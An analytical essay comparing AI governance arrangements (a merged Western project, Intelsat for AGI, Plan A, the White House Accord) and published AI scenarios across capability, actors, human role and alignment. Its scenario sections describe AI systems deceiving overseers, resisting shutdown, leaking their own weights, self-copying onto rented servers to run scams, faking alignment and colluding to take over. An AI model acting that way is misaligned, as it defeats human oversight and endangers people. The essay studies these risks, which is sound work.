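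A simple repeated game shows why memory and equal power matter. Suppose two agents each get 3 points in every round in which both cooperate and 1 point when both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 points, but the partner never cooperates again. Cheating gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability w, the expected loss is 2w/(1 − w), so cooperating earns more when w is above one half.

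If the partner is too weak to punish cheating or to leave, the cheater can keep taking 5 points a round, so cheating scores more points than cooperating however long the relationship lasts.

The main objection to taking comfort from Millidge's argument is that people could end up as the weak partner. AI systems might develop trust, loyalty and a sense of fairness towards each other and extend none of it to us. Evolution made humans cooperative, but that hasn't protected farm animals, which can't bargain with us or withhold their cooperation. By 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse.

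A system that cooperates only out of self-interest, and not because it cares about anyone, will stop when cooperation no longer serves its interests. Companies already trade, keep contracts and protect their reputations, but a world of companies with no people in them would have plenty of cooperation and nobody to benefit from it. Millidge gives good reasons to doubt that competition must end in a single kind of ruthless replicator, but these are not reasons to expect that what emerges instead will look after people.

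### One wise ruler, many traders or nobody in charge

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how likely a "mostly-great future" is, meaning one that achieves most of the possible value, and assume that few kinds of future qualify. A rich and peaceful society might still fall far short, for example by creating digital servants that can't complain about how it treats them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the essay's arguments, he now puts it at 5–10%.

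One ruler could bring about a good outcome by working out what is good and then doing it. Some readers of the essay's drafts expected even a dictator to do this with superintelligent advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse are doubtful. People agree today about goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. That agreement may not last as people pursue their different goals further, just as two people walking in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If there is a moral truth, it may be too strange to motivate the ruler, and if there isn't one, nothing would lead different rulers to the same answer.

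A ruler rich enough to satisfy every personal wish might still not be generous. By the essay's estimate, billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

A future with many actors is more likely to go well if they can trade. Suppose two groups have equal power over 1,000 galaxies. One wants an ordinary human paradise in the Milky Way and cares little about anywhere else, while the other wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets about half of what it wants, but if the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the other 999, each gets almost everything. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily, and AI-enforced contracts could ensure that both sides keep them.

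Having more actors does not by itself make the future better on average. Suppose each actor independently has a 1% chance of ending up with the right values and acting on them, and that the future is worth almost nothing wherever an actor who doesn't do so is in charge. A single ruler then gives a 1% chance of a mostly-great future. With 100 equal actors, the chance that at least one has the right values and acts on them is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, but that actor controls only 1% of the resources. Without trade, the future is still worth 1% of its potential on average. If trade lets a small minority get 90% of what it wants, the average rises to 0.63 × 90%, or about 57%.

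That figure is close to a best case. Trade achieves little when both sides want as many resources as possible and want to use them in incompatible ways. Two groups that both value worship but have different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a majority could ban things that only a minority values. The timing of the bargaining matters too, because people with modest wants can be satisfied with few resources now, but their wants may have become unlimited by the time they are extremely rich.

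Threats are the greatest danger of a world with many traders. An actor that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to cause a great deal of it unless others meet its demands. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If actors use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and spend the rest well, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly below zero. A single ruler has nobody to threaten, so a one-actor world is safer in this respect, provided that the ruler isn't cruel. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats. They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and few others have published on the subject.

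If people no longer take part, a good future depends either on luck or on the AI systems themselves. Competition favors whatever spreads fastest, which is very unlikely to also be what is best. Competing systems would probably still pursue knowledge and build remarkable things, because both are useful for almost any goal. But systems that value knowledge or happiness only as a means will produce less of it than systems that value it for its own sake, just as someone who needs books for work ends up with far fewer than someone who loves owning them.

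AI systems might instead try to work out what is good, and succeed. On reflection, humans, aliens and AI systems might all tend towards the same moral views, or hardly anyone might. MacAskill and Moorhouse find either outcome more plausible than one in which humans agree only with each other. If all of them would agree, a civilisation run by AI could turn out well on its own. If hardly anyone would, a person may find a future under another human's values little better than one under an AI's. Either way, the long-run case for keeping people in charge is weaker than it first appears. The remaining case is more immediate, because people who have lost all their power can't make anyone keep them alive.

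## Arrangements between a single project and an open race

While people still have power, they can influence how many actors control advanced AI. A government could merge its AI companies into one project, let them race, or choose something in between. The options differ in who builds the most capable AI, who may use it and who can veto the builders' decisions.

### One Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects, and examines the effects on racing, the concentration of power and information security. The merged project would be the only one in the West to build frontier AI. It would probably work closely with the US government and could decide who else used its systems.

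Merging Western companies into a single project would mostly stop the racing between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit could be modest, because regulation might slow the companies down without a merger. A merger would also end any "race to the top", in which rivals try to look more responsible than each other.

Merging the West's AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, which would give the US more time to pause just before superintelligence. But a merged project would be more bureaucratic, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. Suppose the US is eight months ahead, pooling speeds it up by four months, and bureaucracy slows it down by two. The lead grows to ten months if China does nothing, but shrinks to seven if a Chinese merger speeds China up by three.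 A government that merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to use the lead for a pause.

A merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in a competitor's system and a motive to expose it, and a merger would remove this check. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have weaker systems. It would also be less independent of the government than several separate companies would be.

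A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Suppose three projects each have an independent 20% chance of losing their model weights to thieves. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A single project would therefore be safer unless the larger prize attracted attacks that raised its chance of theft above 49%. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which could put more effort into stealing the weights.

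They are very unsure whether merging would be good or bad. They tentatively think it would do more harm than good, because they have seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

### The case for merging

Merging looks better if governments are unlikely to regulate competing companies well. Good regulation is hard to write for a new field, and it may be possible to secure one project against the best spies but not five. China might lack the chips to respond, which would give the US a longer lead. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge all these possibilities. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher has more reason to accept a risk of dictatorship in return for less racing.

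Events since 2024 have strengthened parts of this case. The US government's main response to the race has been a voluntary accord, and far more AI compute has gone to the US than to China. But the small gap between the best Chinese and American models suggests a shortage of chips has not kept China far behind. A government that can't regulate several companies may also be bad at running one project, since both tasks need competent and honest officials.

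Several safeguards could make a central project less dangerous:

- Many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them.
- The project publishes its capabilities and risk analyses.
- Its charter forbids it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies.
- It only trains and safety-tests the underlying models, and shares nearly its best ones with private companies.

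The last option would leave one builder but many sellers. All four options are weaker than competition, because a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals, while a monopoly that stops sharing its models only breaks a rule. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several.

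### An international project

Other countries could enforce such rules if they had a share in the project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Member countries would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 calculations outside the project without its approval, and inspectors would check that those models couldn't automate much AI research.

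Votes would depend on ownership:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Other countries and companies that buy shares | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, when to deploy a model and what limits to set on the AI's values, need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders together hold 67%, which is just enough. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founders must also agree, so any four of them can block a major decision.

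The draft treaty that accompanies the plan leaves out this second condition, and the omission could let the US make even major decisions alone. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought 22% and only the remaining 78% counted, the US would hold 52/78 of the votes, which is exactly the two thirds needed.

Voting rights are useful only if the US respects them, so the plan adds physical checks. Half the project's computing power would be outside the US, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founding country would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought concedes that the US might refuse to let others switch off its data centres. Its fallback is for each founding country to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This veto would be much weaker, because the US could continue with its own chips.

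Countries outside the project would also need a reason not to sabotage it. Those in good standing would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. Countries that attacked members or trained very large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. However, a project with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to respect sovereignty, and this risk makes preventive war tempting.

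### Votes and time limits

The details of voting matter a lot if the project ends up ruling the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that this could happen without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide which values to give the first AGI, and the project's governing board is the obvious choice. If AGI then improves itself into superintelligence fast enough, the board controls a system that no other country can resist.

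The note recommends fixed, weighted votes for such a board. If each person had a vote, a country could win control by creating digital citizens. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they gradually stop matching countries' populations. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one then grows tenfold, each of its citizens has a tenth as much say as a citizen of the other.

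Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the US would probably never accept a global one. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. Comparing these multiples is a reasonable way to measure how many moral views the project would consider, but a poor way to measure fairness, because it makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss.

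The arrangement would also be temporary. The draft treaty requires members to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The delay would let them think more carefully, with AI's help, about how to govern the world. But whoever benefits from the temporary rules may by then be strong enough to keep those rules in place. A time limit is therefore most effective if the kill switches still work when it expires.

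Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes two less ambitious ideas. The first would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. The second would have the US pause frontier development for a month when AI reaches an agreed threshold, and call a convention to draft treaties. A month is very short for diplomacy, and Forethought is unsure how anyone would enforce any resulting treaties.

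Forethought tentatively prefers the international project to the other feasible options but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The person who wrote the note has since become more hesitant. Self-improvement may turn out less explosive than the plan assumes, and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons, either of which would weaken the case for a monopoly.

### Plan A

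The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes slowing AI down while increasing the number of developers at the frontier. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. In the meantime, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

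1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design or make them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and power use. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing.
4. Companies keep building and selling AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together.
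5. In the mid-2030s, they hold the limit at about the level of the best human experts, and use billions of these AIs to work on alignment.
6. Once they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they let them control things such as nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use these in a coup. People continue to make ordinary policy.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan whose core is making all AI research public. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. Other countries and companies could then notice a dangerous project and object to it. Each superpower would also leave its data centres vulnerable to destruction by the other, so neither could break the deal without risking its own AI industry. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides deliberately arrange it.

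The 1.5% of chips that remain unmonitored limit how long the deal can last. If the monitored stock doubles every year and the hidden stock cannot grow, the hidden share falls below 0.05% after five years. But published research and better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Alexander also expects the deal to weaken over time, as arms control treaties have, so the plan moves as fast as is thought safe.

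Under Plan A, many actors would build AI, but only two would have a real veto. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote.

### Objections to Plan A

The plan specifies how each side could punish the other but not how they would settle a dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, cites an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider it too dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that a treaty is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that neither country would expose its economy to its main rival without such rules.

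Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present situation, and that he would welcome a better structure. Intelsat for AGI has the voting rules that Plan A lacks, but they give the US a majority, which China would be unlikely to accept. Two equal powers need either a tiebreaker or a rule for what happens when they disagree. One simple rule would keep the capability limit at its current level until both agree to raise it, though this would not settle disputes over what counts as a breach.

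The threat to destroy data centres may also be less stable than nuclear deterrence, because AI has no obvious red line. A country might also use the threat for unrelated reasons. For example, suppose US output is 100, of which 40 depends on AI data centres, and Chinese output is 80, of which 16 does. If each destroys the other's data centres, the US is left with 60 and China with 64, so China becomes the larger power despite losing a fifth of its economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could invite seizure or a hasty attack after a false alarm, because they can't survive a first strike as some nuclear forces can. He thinks cooperation with China is possible, but favours smaller steps such as crisis hotlines and shared tests for specific dangers.

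China may also see no need for a deal. According to the forum critique, China trails in AI by perhaps eight months but leads in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken China's motive, but argues that the US would then have more reason to want a deal.

Privacy is another concern, because inspectors could read what people ask AI systems. According to the critique, the plan would eventually allow the equivalent of 100,000 current chips to run with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps users' data, about a millionth of the 100 billion that would run without one. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the charge that the plan amounts to a "global panopticon". Tracking where chips are is far less intrusive than reading what passes through them, so the objection applies mainly to reading. Kokotajlo says the plan would still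 work with much more private use, which suggests that the limit could be far looser.

Some critics think the plan shares too much knowledge. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research would probably lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware, where no inspector would find it, and wanted to restrict what researchers may publish. Another replied that only the two governments would then know such an algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Kokotajlo thinks a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

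A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that companies would stay private. A government that believed superintelligence was coming, and was as dangerous as the plan assumes, might take them over. The US already has legal powers that could help it do so. Plan A would then become a contest between two national projects, with the inspections but without the dozens of independent companies.

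### The White House Accord

The arrangement in force in the US is much closer to an open race. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

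The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", so it could lead to something stricter. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord's signatories and supporters already disagree about this. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a government task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January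 2027 (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). There is also a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but each company still makes the main choices: how fast to develop AI, which models to keep for internal use and whom to sell to. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies also define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

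Letting companies choose their auditors could make the audits much weaker. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 30% chance of approving a poor set of controls. A company with an assigned auditor would get those controls approved 30% of the time. A company that can ask all three and hire the most lenient would get them approved 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the time. The January standards could reduce this problem if they are specific enough to leave auditors little discretion. They would still not limit speed, and in Gan's model most of the reduction in risk comes from a common rule that limits speed.

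### Many providers and wide access

A government could instead keep several companies developing AI, regulate the most dangerous work and make sure most people can use AI that is nearly as good as the best. The main argument for this is that people with good AI are harder to dominate. They can check what companies and officials tell them, defend their computers and do work that others will pay for. Competition supports wide access without relying on anyone's goodwill, because companies gain by selling better systems to more people at lower prices.

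Having many providers also makes it harder to cut off critics. Suppose a government presses ten companies to stop serving an opposition newspaper, and each independently gives in with probability 0.8. The newspaper loses access to all of them with probability 0.8^10, or 11%, compared with 80% if there is only one provider. But a terrorist benefits in the same way. If each company independently blocks a dangerous request 95% of the time, a terrorist who tries all ten gets it through with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, compared with 5% for one provider. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing warnings about dangerous customers, but a government could abuse the same system to blacklist its opponents. They could also offer access only through their own servers, since they cannot take back published model weights.

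Wide access does little to prevent a takeover if the companies keep much stronger models for themselves. *AI 2040* recommends limiting the gap between internal and public models, and the otherwise hostile forum critique agrees. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the leading project could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms.

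The tenfold rule has the advantage of limiting how far ahead the leader is in capability, instead of in months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, rivals can buy models about a year behind. If AI research speeds this up to tenfold every three months, they can buy models three months behind. At that rate, a rule that required companies to release every model within six months would let the gap grow to a hundredfold. But under the tenfold rule, every company that bought the weights would have to protect them, so a thief could choose the one with the worst security.

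### How the arrangements compare

The table lists the most likely way each arrangement would fail. "Wide access" assumes that a public body has to approve the training of much more capable AI, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest for a world with several projects.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who may use it | Who can veto | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race under the accord | Any company with enough money and chips | Customers the company chooses | Nobody outside the company | Companies neglect safety to stay ahead |
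| One Western project | A project close to the US government | Whoever the project allows | US leaders and any checks they leave in place | Its leaders ignore the checks and seize power |
| Central training, private sales | One project trains models and companies adapt them | The companies' customers | The project's overseers | The project keeps its best models for itself |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies the project hires | Members and countries in good standing | The US, or any four founders on major decisions | The US takes control, or outsiders attack |
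| Plan A | Dozens of companies in monitored data centres | Everyone, up to the capability limit | The US and China | The deal collapses, or a false alarm leads to attacks |
| Wide access | Several regulated companies | Almost everyone | The body that approves training | Small groups misuse AI, or regulation is too weak |

A government can merge companies later, but a single project that has built superintelligence may be too powerful for anyone to split up, which is a reason to start with several companies. Waiting is also risky, because Forethought expects the government of the leading country to step in anyway once a company comes close to AGI. If nobody has prepared a better arrangement by then, the government will probably set up a national project in a hurry and without other countries.

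## Published scenarios compared on the four variables

Scenario writers try to work out what would happen under each of these arrangements by describing possible futures in detail, often month by month. Comparing two scenarios that share most of their assumptions can give readers some idea of what difference one variable makes, though writers rarely change only one thing.

In an early systematic study in 2022, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey surveyed experts about the likelihood and impact of different AI futures. The experts were more confident in a world of many interacting AI systems than in one with a single powerful agent. Detailed stories help show how one situation turns into another, which ratings like these don't.

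### One vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings, and a single vote determines which one occurs. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, has built Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and officials must vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

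In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. People still approve the major decisions, but they almost always accept what the AI recommends. The leading American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, talk their countries into an arms build-up and then into a peace deal. Under the deal, one shared system, Consensus-1, replaces both. It serves its predecessors' goals and kills almost everyone in 2030.

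In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, catches them telling contradictory lies, and shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, against Agent-4's 70-fold. To protect the US lead, the president has rival companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The committee then shapes the future. Rodriguez and Cox describe this ending as an irreversible concentration of power and the other as human extinction.

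The scenario's two endings diverge at a committee vote, which would go the other way if two members changed their minds. Human involvement changes first, because in one ending people use their off-switch while it still works. But alignment and the number of American developers change soon afterwards, so comparing the endings doesn't isolate the effect of the off-switch. The vote takes place only because researchers caught Agent-4, and according to a note to the scenario, it was very plausible that they wouldn't have.

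### Three close rivals instead of one leader

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, makes two main changes to this story. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. Kokotajlo admits in a comment that the slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

In Veld's version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins forces with China's leading AI. The two American rivals merge, and the president later sells them most of OpenBrain's compute. Their system, Elara-3, is aligned. Agent-4 then leaks its own weights, and more than a dozen countries run it because they fear American domination. After a drone attack on a data centre brings the world close to war, the three AI systems make a deal. The two misaligned ones get three quarters of space, and Elara-3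 manages the rest for the US and its allies.

People fare better in Veld's scenario than in the race ending of *AI 2027*, which Veld attributes partly to the larger number of developers. With more developers, at least one is more likely to succeed at alignment, and competition for customers brings powerful models to market early, so the public and the government notice the danger sooner. But Veld also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the government more competent than in *AI 2027*. Veld gives little weight to the main drawback of more rivals, the pressure to do less alignment work, because OpenBrain already devoted only 3% of its compute to alignment in *AI 2027*. In Gan's model, by contrast, a third developer sharply raises the risk.

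The choice of deal terms also affects the outcome. The misaligned systems estimate that a takeover would have only a 10% chance of success, yet the deal gives them 75% of space. Veld explains that Elara-3 hates the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. An aligned system that was more willing to fight might have kept much more for people, or might have started a war.

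### Ten endings from nine yes-or-no questions

In *The future of AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop it.

CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent of each other, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether one developer is a year ahead. Each factor became a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. CFG then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with feedback from 20 experts.

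This method, called morphological analysis, makes writers consider combinations they might not have thought of, but they still use their own judgement to filter them. CFG left out a world with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, not because that world was unlikely. It also gave no likelihoods for its scenarios, so readers can't infer how likely a bad ending is from the number of bad endings.

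The table describes these scenarios and the three earlier endings in terms of the four variables. Some entries are approximate.

| Ending | Capability | Actors | People's role | Alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Superintelligence | US and China, then one AI system | Approve in name only | Misaligned | Extinction |
| Slowdown | Superintelligence | One merged US project, with China behind | A committee decides | Obedient to the committee | A small group controls the future |
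| Veld's deal | Superhuman | One merged US project, China and two misaligned systems | US leaders decide; others are deceived | One system serves the US; two are misaligned | People keep a quarter of space |
| Plateau: A bright winter | Useful but limited tools | Many companies | Decide | Mostly obedient | AI becomes an ordinary tool |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Capable agents | Anyone who downloads a model | Decide, some with bad intentions | Obedient to any user | Waves of cyberattacks |
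| Big AI: The agent economy | Agents that need guidance | Five US firms and a European rival | Direct the agents | Mostly obedient | Uneven growth, but a choice of suppliers |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Agents that need guidance | Five US firms that avoid competing | Oversee the agents | Obedient to the firms | Europe loses services it relies on |
| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Superhuman | A few firms licensed under a treaty | Governments set limits | Obedient | Fast growth, concentrated power |
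| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Level of specialist scientists | US and China | Governments restrict use | Uncertain | The pause starts to break down |
| Arms race: Hot war | Strong in military tasks | US and China | Barely involved once fighting starts | Apparently obedient | War over Taiwan and a nuclear threat |
| Arms race: Multipolar world | Strong in military tasks | US, China and the EU | Leaders and inspectors decide | Apparently obedient | An uneasy truce |
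| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | Superintelligence | Many AI systems | Are consulted | Mostly friendly to people | Abundance without control |
| Take-off: Loss of control | Superintelligence | Many AI systems, then one | Approve, then have no say | Misaligned | People live in enclaves |

Endings that share a main story are the most useful to compare. The two Plateau endings differ in whether a company's last giant training run succeeds, so their outcomes depend on AI capability. In the two Arms race endings, China either invades Taiwan or blockades it, and after the blockade both sides make concessions. The AI is the same in both endings, so whether there is a war depends on the leaders' choices.

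The two endings of Take-off come closest to varying only alignment. In both, by 2030 AI runs whole organisations, and people approve its recommendations because it is nearly always right. In one ending, the systems go on treating people well, while in the other they had only pretended to be aligned, and by 2196 the human population has fallen to 220 million. Human approval is the same in both and makes no difference to the result. This fits the evidence that reviewers struggle against a system that is trying to pass review, but it isn't independent evidence, because CFG wrote the scenario so that nobody notices the pretence.

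### The UK government's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), updates scenarios the office created in 2023. For the original set, the office took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the update, the office rewrote the scenarios, treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than that of early 2026.

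| Scenario | Capability | Actors | People's role | Alignment | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Several, with a narrow US lead | Limit and check AI's work | Occasional surprises | Little growth, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | 1 | Many companies and countries | Check in on fairly independent agents | Some systems escape control | More growth, frequent attacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Several US companies | Stay involved in most tasks | Generally obedient | A boom with stable unemployment |
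| Transformation Economy | 3 | Two US companies | Approve strategy but rarely override AI | Generally obedient | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
| Take-Off | 5 | One US partnership, with China close behind | Approve almost everything | Misaligned | AI with hidden goals runs critical systems |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same level of capability and similarly reliable AI. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole roles, and only half of the people they replace find new work. This suggests that human involvement can matter a great deal even when capability is the same. But the two scenarios also differ on all five other scores, including international cooperation, as do Slow Burn and Open Frontier, so we can't tell from either pair which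 difference matters most.

### The combinations for highly capable AI

None of these sets covers every combination of the variables. The next table does, for AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most work. In the second column, "People" means that people make the important decisions and can enforce a refusal, and "AI" means that people at most learn of decisions or approve them automatically. The outcomes are judgements, and the last column gives the kind of evidence behind each.

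| Actors | Who decides | AI systems | Likeliest outcome | Main failure | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | People | Obedient | Rule by whoever controls the AI | Dictatorship | History of coups; arguments about replacing soldiers and officials |
| One | People | Broadly aligned | Prosperity, with mistakes that people can correct | Insiders retrain the AI to serve them | Argument; nobody has built such a system |
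| One | People | Misaligned | Apparent control, until the AI can act alone | The AI deceives its overseers | Argument; tests of human reviewers |
| One | AI | Obedient | The ruler's instructions continue indefinitely | A cruel or mistaken order becomes permanent | Arguments about lock-in |
| One | AI | Broadly aligned | Comfort without influence | The AI is wrong about what people want, and nobody can correct it | Philosophical argument |
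| One | AI | Misaligned | Permanent loss of power, perhaps extinction | The AI removes people as obstacles | Argument; scenarios |
| Many | People | Obedient | An uneasy balance of power | War, or an attack by a small group | Bargaining theory; nuclear history |
| Many | People | Broadly aligned | Prosperity with continuing disputes | Rivals drop the restrictions to get ahead | Race models |
| Many | People | Misaligned | Repeated incidents that people contain at first | Many systems fail or collude at once | Incidents in 2026; small experiments |
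| Many | AI | Obedient | Owners stay rich while most people lose influence | Competition leaves even owners with little control | Disputed economic arguments |
| Many | AI | Broadly aligned | AI systems bargain well on people's behalf | Systems that spend less on people outgrow the rest | Simple growth models |
| Many | AI | Misaligned | AI systems divide power among themselves | They fight a war or unite against people | Argument; scenarios |

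The evidence is weakest for a single actor, because nobody has ever held that much power. Evidence for the many-actor rows comes from wars, markets and experiments with groups of agents, though all of these involve people, or AI much weaker than the table assumes. Broadly aligned AI with people in charge looks best whether there is one actor or many, but nobody can test this because no system that capable exists.

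### When AI is less capable

When AI is less capable, most of these outcomes are milder because institutions still need people. A single dominant supplier can overcharge its customers or cut them off, as in Silicon blackmail, but it can't easily rule them.

Misaligned AI is also easier to contain if it is not superintelligent. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, an AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer and the US military shut the copies down. Governments and companies then spend more on safety. If a superintelligence did the same, people might be unable to respond.

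Some mistakes are hard to reverse even when the AI is weaker. In Decentralised mayhem, researchers remove the safeguards from a published model, and nobody can recall the copies. At this level of capability, having many actors is therefore more of a concern for misuse than for takeover.

### Combinations that turn into others

Several of the situations in the table are unlikely to last. If people control a misaligned system, they either find the problem and fix it or lose control once the system is strong enough. If many actors keep people in charge, competition pushes each of them to let AI decide. A single ruler might also hand over decisions to save effort.

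Mergers can turn many actors into one. In *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario, the US government combines rival companies because it fears China. In GO-Science's Take-Off, it has already merged them into a public-private partnership. The outlook for Transformation Economy includes the US nationalising its leading companies. In each case the government is responding to an outside threat, so competition between countries can reduce the number of actors within them.

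AI systems can also merge by agreement. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, in Loss of control and in Veld's scenario, rival systems build a new one to enforce a deal between them. Veld explains that each side would keep a bargain only until it could seize power alone, so they need an enforcer stronger than either, much as people accept a government that stops their neighbours from stealing. The treaty in Veld's scenario shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute until the enforcer is ready.

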